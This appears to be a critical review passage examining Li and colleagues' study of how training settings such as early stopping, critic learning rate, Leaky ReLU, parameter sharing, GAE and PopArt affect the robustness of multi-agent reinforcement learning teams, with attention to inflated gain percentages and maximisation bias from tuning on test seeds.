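In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. This is partly because the settings include some extreme values, whereas all three algorithms are established methods. One change of setting shifted robustness by as much as 1,123%, but percentages this large are mostly a product of how the study measures gains:

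gain = (*R*new − *R*default) / (*R*default − *R*untrained),

where each *R* is a reward. Suppose an untrained team earns −100 under attack, the default team 0 and the new team 20. The gain is 20%. If the default team earns only −98 and the new one −78, the same 20 points count as a gain of 1,000%. To limit such cases, Li and colleagues pulled in the most extreme 5% of values before averaging.

The table shows six of the changes they tested. The *t* value is the size of the average difference divided by its standard error. The last column gives each change's weight in a regression that uses the gains from individual settings to predict the gain from each task's best combination of settings. A positive weight suggests that a change still helps when combined with others.

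| Change | Effect on its own | *t* | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best version of the team, not the last | Better | 6.16 | – |
| Critic learns ten times faster than the actor | Better | 10.02 | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | Better | 6.31 | −0.24 |
| One network shared by all agents | Worse | 7.01 | 0.89 |
| No GAE | Better | 7.44 | −0.57 |
| No PopArt | Better | 4.84 | 2.05 |

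The *t* values overstate the certainty because a team's three scores (clean return, robustness and resilience) are not independent. For settings that apply to all three algorithms, the tests use 162 pairs, which matches 18 tasks, three algorithms and three scores per team. Even if a team's three scores always moved together, every *t* value would stay above 2.7. The regression is much less reliable, because it estimates 27 weights, probably from the same 162 data points.

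**Early stopping** measures a team's clean return, robustness and resilience at regular intervals during training and keeps the version with the highest sum. Li and colleagues argue that this helps because robustness keeps changing after clean return levels off. On average, it raised robustness by 13.62% and the other two scores by less than 3%. But the last version is one of the candidates, so the chosen version can never have a lower sum than the last one, and the significant *t* value was almost guaranteed. Testing the chosen version on attacks not used to choose it would show how much of the gain is real.

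**A critic that learns faster than the actor** can keep its estimates up to date as the policy changes, which agrees with theoretical work on when such algorithms converge. This change helped both alone and in combination, and it has the best support of the six. But the theory is about stable learning, so the team may be more robust simply because it is better trained.

**Leaky ReLU.** A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input. If its input is always negative, it stops learning and is called dead. Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope, so the unit keeps learning. Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can suddenly activate a dead unit and introduce errors. They don't report how many units were dead or whether perturbations activated them, and leaky ReLU's small negative weight is not evidence that it helps in combination.

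With parameter sharing, agents use one network and learn from each other's experience, but they find it harder to learn different roles. Li and colleagues add that a shared policy may be more vulnerable when teammates are under attack. Sharing did harm on average but helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. The weight for sharing is positive because the best combinations used it only where it helped. The reported test seems to include results for all three algorithms, although the appendix says HAPPO does not support sharing.

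Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) estimates how much better an action was than expected. At each step, it calculates the prediction error δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ), where *V* is the critic's estimate. It then adds up the prediction errors from that step onward, giving later ones less weight. Inaccuracies in *V* therefore affect every term. Li and colleagues suspect that these inaccuracies grow when rewards are sparse and erratic. They support this by comparing rewards over an episode in a robot-hand task and in multi-agent MuJoCo, where rewards are steadier, but they do not measure how inaccurate the critic is.

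**PopArt** rescales the critic's targets as the size of the returns changes. Removing it has the largest positive weight in the regression. Li and colleagues suggest that PopArt is unnecessary when returns stay at a similar scale.

They checked the last three choices on standard test beds with MAPPO. The table gives average rewards over five seeds.

| Task | Default | No GAE | No PopArt | No sharing |
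|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, spread | −27.56 | −26.12 | −31.86 | −27.25 |
| StarCraft, 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| MuJoCo, Ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Removing GAE cut the reward on HalfCheetah by two thirds but made little difference in StarCraft. Sharing parameters between agents improved results in StarCraft and worsened them in MuJoCo, where agents control different joints. Whether the advice to turn off GAE and PopArt holds therefore depends on the task. These results don't include rewards under perturbation, so they don't show how the choices affect robustness on the standard test beds.

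### How much of the gain would survive a new attack

Li and colleagues chose the best combination of training settings for each task. These combinations raised clean return by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% compared with the default settings.

Li and colleagues chose the settings by the sum of these three scores and then reported the same scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "maximisation bias" for the resulting error. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the setting with the highest score will look about 19 points better than it is, on average. The usual remedy is to test the chosen setting again with new random seeds, but they measured robustness and resilience on the same five seeds as clean return.

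Tuning with few seeds and tuning separately for each task both make the bias worse. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that with ten seeds or fewer, tuning separately for each task gave a bias several times larger than choosing one setting for all tasks. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, showed that settings can overfit to the seeds used for tuning and recommended separate seeds for tuning and testing.

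The bias may still be modest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language models and found that tuning on the test data usually inflated scores only slightly. It also barely changed the ranking of models when all had the same advantage. But Li and colleagues compare tuned teams with default ones, so only one side has the advantage, which Fregonara and colleagues consider unfair.

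The best evidence that the gains are not just luck comes from ERNIE, the smoothness penalty of Bukharin and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained new teams with ERNIE, using the settings they had already chosen for undefended teams. Robustness was 65.83% higher and clean return 89.43% higher than with ERNIE at default settings. Luck in the original runs should not carry over to newly trained teams. However, the tasks were the same, the perturbations probably were too, and early stopping could have selected the best version of each new team by its test scores. The 65.83% also measures only how much tuning improves teams trained with ERNIE. Li and colleagues don't report how much ERNIE adds to a tuned team.

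Much of the added robustness may come from better play in general. Suppose an untrained team earns nothing, and a default team earns 100 normally and 60 under attack. With the average gains from tuning for undefended teams, these rewards rise to about 153 and 81. The tuned team earns more under attack, but it loses 72 points to the attack instead of 40 and keeps 53% of its normal reward instead of 60%. A designer who wants the highest reward under attack should still prefer the tuned team.

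A stricter test would use only some of the perturbations, such as noise and gradient attacks, to choose the settings and which version to keep. It would then test each team against new adversaries trained to beat it. The part of the gain that comes from better play would probably remain if the new attacks were mild. There is less reason to expect this under severe attacks, because Li and colleagues found that clean return predicts little there and that robustness carries over poorly between kinds of perturbation.

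It is also unclear how far the advice applies to QMIX, the target of most of the StarCraft attacks. Li and colleagues tested only policy-gradient methods because most of their tasks need continuous actions. QMIX has no separate critic to speed up and doesn't use GAE, so only some of the choices, such as early stopping, Leaky ReLU and parameter sharing, could apply directly.
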